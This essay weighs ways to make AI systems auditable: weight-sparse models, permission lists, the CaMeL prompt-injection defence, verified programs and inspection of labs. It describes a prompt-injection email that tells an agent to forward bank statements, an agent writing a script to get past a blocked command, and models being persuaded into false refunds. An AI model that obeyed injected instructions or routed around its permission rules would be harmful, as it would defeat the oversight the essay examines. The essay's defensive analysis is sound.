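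### A readable general model

Weight-sparse networks come closest to a language model that people can read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a statement from Anthropic that most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning, though according to a reply, the largest ones may have used more.

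The table shows how long such runs would take on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed.

| Model | Operations | As trained | Readable, at 100 times | Readable, at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146 days | 40 years | 400 years |
| Most recent Claude models | at most 10²⁶ | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |

A lab would need between 10 million and 100 million of these chips to train a readable Grok 4 in 146 days. If it rented them at $2 an hour each, the run would cost $70 billion to $700 billion, compared with $0.7 billion for the opaque version. Each answer would also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, so the higher costs would continue after training.

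Waiting for more chips would not solve the problem. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, sales would take five years to grow a hundredfold and seven and a half to grow a thousandfold, and labs with opaque models could use the new chips too. Compute for frontier training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year, so a hundredfold to thousandfold gap would put a readable model trained with frontier compute 2.9 to 4.3 years behind. If better data and algorithms also tripled the value of each operation every year, the lag would shrink to 1.7 to 2.6 years.

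These figures extrapolate from very small models, and the multiplier could be different at frontier scale. Even a lab that accepted the multiplier might not get a readable model. Gao and colleagues expect that their method would produce extremely large and complicated circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, and they acknowledge that such models may work in ways that can't be described simply. For now, no lab could require its general model to be readable and still have a frontier model.

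A leading lab could afford to train a smaller readable model for research. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, and a weight-sparse model of similar ability would take 100 to 1,000 times as many, or 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, which is less than Grok 4 took. But customers would have little use for a 2020-level model.

A lab that wanted its main product to be partly readable could add a concept layer, which appears to reduce performance far less. Madsen and colleagues designed theirs so that engineers can trace an output to words in the prompt, to named concepts and to similar passages in the training data. If a medical assistant recommended a dangerous dose, an engineer might find that the concept "veterinary medicine" contributed heavily to the answer, look up the passages behind it, and suppress the concept without retraining. Most of the network would still be opaque, so the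 layer works well for investigating a mistake after someone notices it, but engineers cannot use it to establish what the model will never do.

### Readable components around an opaque model

Labs already put readable rules around opaque models. Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic released in 2025, checks many of its actions against a list of permissions. Anthropic's documentation describes rules that forbid an action, rules that require a person's approval, and rules that allow an action, with the forbidding rules taking priority. A company's list might begin like this:

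```
deny:   read the file of passwords
ask:    publish code to the shared repository
allow:  run the project's tests
```

The model that proposes the actions stays opaque, but anyone can read the list in a minute. The agent loses capability mainly because it sometimes has to wait for a person. The list can also be incomplete, since a rule that blocks one command may not stop a script the agent writes to do the same thing. Anthropic therefore also offers a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and websites the agent can reach.

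Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, measured what a stricter arrangement costs. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email that says to forward the user's bank statements. Their system, CaMeL, works roughly like this:

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
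2. A second model reads the emails and extracts facts from them, but cannot take any actions.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks readable rules, such as "send this document only to people who already have access to it".

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test while guaranteeing that its rules held, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The capability cost is therefore about 8%, assuming that an agent acting at random completes none. That is a modest loss for a guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the rules that somebody wrote. The model that reads emails can still misread one and give the program a wrong date.

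Other protective components would be much harder to make readable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers that screen for requests about dangerous weapons. These classifiers are language models because people can word the same request in countless ways, and a list of forbidden phrases would miss most of them. A lab that insisted on readable filters would probably get worse ones, making its product less safe.

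As a compromise, Gao and colleagues suggest that a lab could train a weight-sparse model alongside a frontier model, but only on a narrow set of situations that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusals. This would take much less compute than covering everything the frontier model can do. The sparse model would still be only an explanation of the policy in use.

### Deploying a program instead of the model

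In the third arrangement, the opaque model does its work before deployment. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google DeepMind in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. One program it found helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, its free processors can't be used for new jobs, so the program scores each possible assignment to reduce this waste. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

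Google DeepMind had also tried deep reinforcement learning on this problem. It preferred the program, which performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Engineers could also read the program before it controlled any machines. The task was unusually well suited to this approach, though, because it had only a few named inputs and Google could test each candidate in a simulator based on real workloads.

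The same arrangement is routine in ordinary software development, where AI writes much of the code and the finished software runs without the AI. But often nobody audits the code, as at the company that He and colleagues studied.

A lab that adopted this requirement would have to define "program" carefully. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes how the company's model built a simulator of the human body and improved a controller until the simulated person could walk for 11.2 seconds. The model adjusted rewards as it worked, which suggests that it trained the controller with reinforcement learning. An auditor could read all the code that trained such a controller and still not know how it determines where each foot goes. The rule would have to cover the finished policy, including any files of learned numbers that it loads.

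### Turning learned behaviour into verified code

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed a more ambitious version in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want powerful AI systems to run only code that comes with a mathematical proof of safety. Applied to one learned skill, the proposal works like this:

1. Train a neural network to perform the task.
2. Use AI to work out what the network has learned, and rewrite it as ordinary code.
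3. Write down precisely what the code must and must not do.
4. Have an AI search for a proof that the code meets this specification.
5. Check the proof with a small, trusted program, and run the code only if the proof is valid.

Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the code or the proof, because checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one is extremely hard. A wrong or deceptive proof would fail the check. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs only code with a valid proof.

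Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested the rewriting step in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, then simplified each network and searched for a formula that reproduced its internal steps. This recovered working Python programs for 32 tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs without looking inside a network, solved 30 tasks but failed on 13 of those 32. The results show that extraction is possible when a network has learned a short algorithm. Language models are now much better at programming, so for tasks like these it is easier to ask one for the program directly.

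A payment rule shows what a proof can and cannot do. Suppose an agent may spend at most $500 a day:

```
if spent_today + amount <= 500:  pay, then add amount to spent_today
otherwise:                       ask a person
```

The proof is that the total starts the day at zero and the rule never makes a payment that would take it above $500. But if the agent has spent $400 and two requests for $100 arrive at the same instant, the rule may check both against the old total and make both payments, which brings the total to $600. The proof is valid, but it assumes that requests arrive one at a time. Engineers could write a better specification that covers this case, but they would have to think of the case first.

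Physical and social harms are harder to rule out by proof. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the world would require detailed models and measurements that nobody has. Proving that a robot will never injure a person requires a model of how people move, and the proof is only as good as that model. Words such as "injure" and "deceive" also have no accepted formal definition. Neither problem is serious for the payment rule, because it limits a number in a database.

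Another objection used to be the labour involved. Researchers needed about 20 person-years to build and verify seL4, an operating-system kernel with roughly 9,000 lines of code, which they finished in 2009. AI models can now write long proofs that a computer checks, so this objection is much weaker. People still have to write the right specification, and some learned skills may have no program short enough to read.

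### Tasks that a program cannot take over

Open-ended conversation is the clearest case against requiring an auditable form. A user might ask for help with a tax form, a poem or a strange noise in a car, and no one can list the possible requests in advance or specify a correct answer to each. A program that handled them would need most of the knowledge in the language model, and would probably be far too large to audit. Programs also cannot handle perception, so the robot programs described earlier call neural networks to find objects.

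Many products mix these tasks with others that a program can do well. In a shop's customer-service agent, for example, a language model could talk to the customer while a program decides on refunds:

```
if the order is in the database and less than 30 days old
and the customer reports damage
and this keeps the customer's refunds this year ≤ $200: refund
otherwise:                                              pass to a person
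```

The second condition depends on the language model, which judges whether the customer is reporting damage. A customer might convince it that an undamaged item is broken. The other conditions rely on the shop's records, so an auditor can still show that no customer gets more than $200 a year this way, as long as the program handles one request at a time. With a million customers, that limit allows losses of $200 million, so the shop would also want a limit on total refunds per day. An auditor can spot the missing daily limit by reading four lines, without knowing anything about the language model.

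### Costs that labs have accepted for safety

Labs have recently given up some capability or time for safety. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot AI found that hacking skill had grown from security content in its general data and from security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to let anyone download, but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot then gave the model a short hint and the source code of software with recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how often the model could take control of the program within three attempts.

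*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. If random attempts solve nothing, the capability cost formula gives a loss of about 10%. Moonshot gave up roughly a sixth of the improvement since K3.

The fall in the hacking score is a poor guide to how much capability a lab would lose by requiring readability, because Moonshot wanted that score to fall, whereas a readability requirement would reduce abilities that customers pay for. Moonshot's published comparison does not include any loss on useful work. That loss was probably small, since the released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

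Anthropic's recent delay is a closer comparison. The company chose on its own to postpone the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, describes the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

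A delay can be expressed as a compute multiplier. If frontier training compute grows fivefold each year, a lab that falls *t* years behind gives up a factor of 5^*t* in compute.

| Time behind | Compute multiplier | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.2 | Anthropic's delay |
| 3 months | 1.5 | A typical lead between American labs |
| 1 year | 5 | The top of Amodei's range for the lead over Chinese models |
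| 2.9 years | 100 | Weight-sparse model, low estimate |
| 4.3 years | 1,000 | Weight-sparse model, high estimate |

By this measure, a readable general model would set a lab back 25 to 37 times as far as Anthropic's delay. The difference is even larger than that, because the delay happens once, while a readability requirement would hold a lab back on every model. Staff can also do useful work during a delay, and one reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs.

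The comparison does support requirements that would set labs back less. Labs have shown they will give up the equivalent of a few weeks of progress. Readable permission rules, or programs for well-defined tasks, may well require a smaller sacrifice, since they leave the general model unchanged.

### Competition and shared rules

A lab that alone accepts a large loss of capability may lose customers to other labs, whose opaque models would then do the work anyway. If the table is roughly right, a lab with a three-month lead loses it once making its models readable multiplies the compute it needs by more than about 1.5. A concept layer might stay below that limit, but weight-sparse training far exceeds it.

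Amodei argues that competition can also reward caution. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers can have a similar effect. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, and he gives no figures. The effect is plausible for a practice that delays a lab by a few weeks, but recruits and customers seem unlikely to make up for a model three years out of date.

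A rule that applied to every lab would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. If it applied only to American labs, setting them back by more than 6 to 12 months would let Chinese labs overtake them. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) makes a similar argument about slowing AI development. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and because the American lead is much shorter than that, countries would probably have to coordinate.

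Labs would also have to be able to check that their competitors comply. Moonshot's figures are hard to check because they come from an in-house test, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without the version that Moonshot trained on the full data. NIST, the US standards agency, ran a test called ExploitBench on the earlier Kimi K3 and other models, and published how many tasks each model completed at every stage of building an exploit. A competitor can dispute a result like that by running the same test.

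Inspectors would need a comparable test for readability. A limit on program size would be easy to evade, because a 50-line program could load ten gigabytes of learned weights. Inspectors would therefore have to count data files as well as code, and run the program with no connection to any other model. They could then plant faults in copies of the program and publish the share that independent auditors find in a fixed number of hours.

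Anyone could carry out these checks on a program that a lab publishes. But when a policy runs on the lab's own servers, outsiders cannot tell whether it is the one they audited. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who come from outside the company but have access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could compare the audited file with the one in use, and do so again whenever the lab updates the policy.
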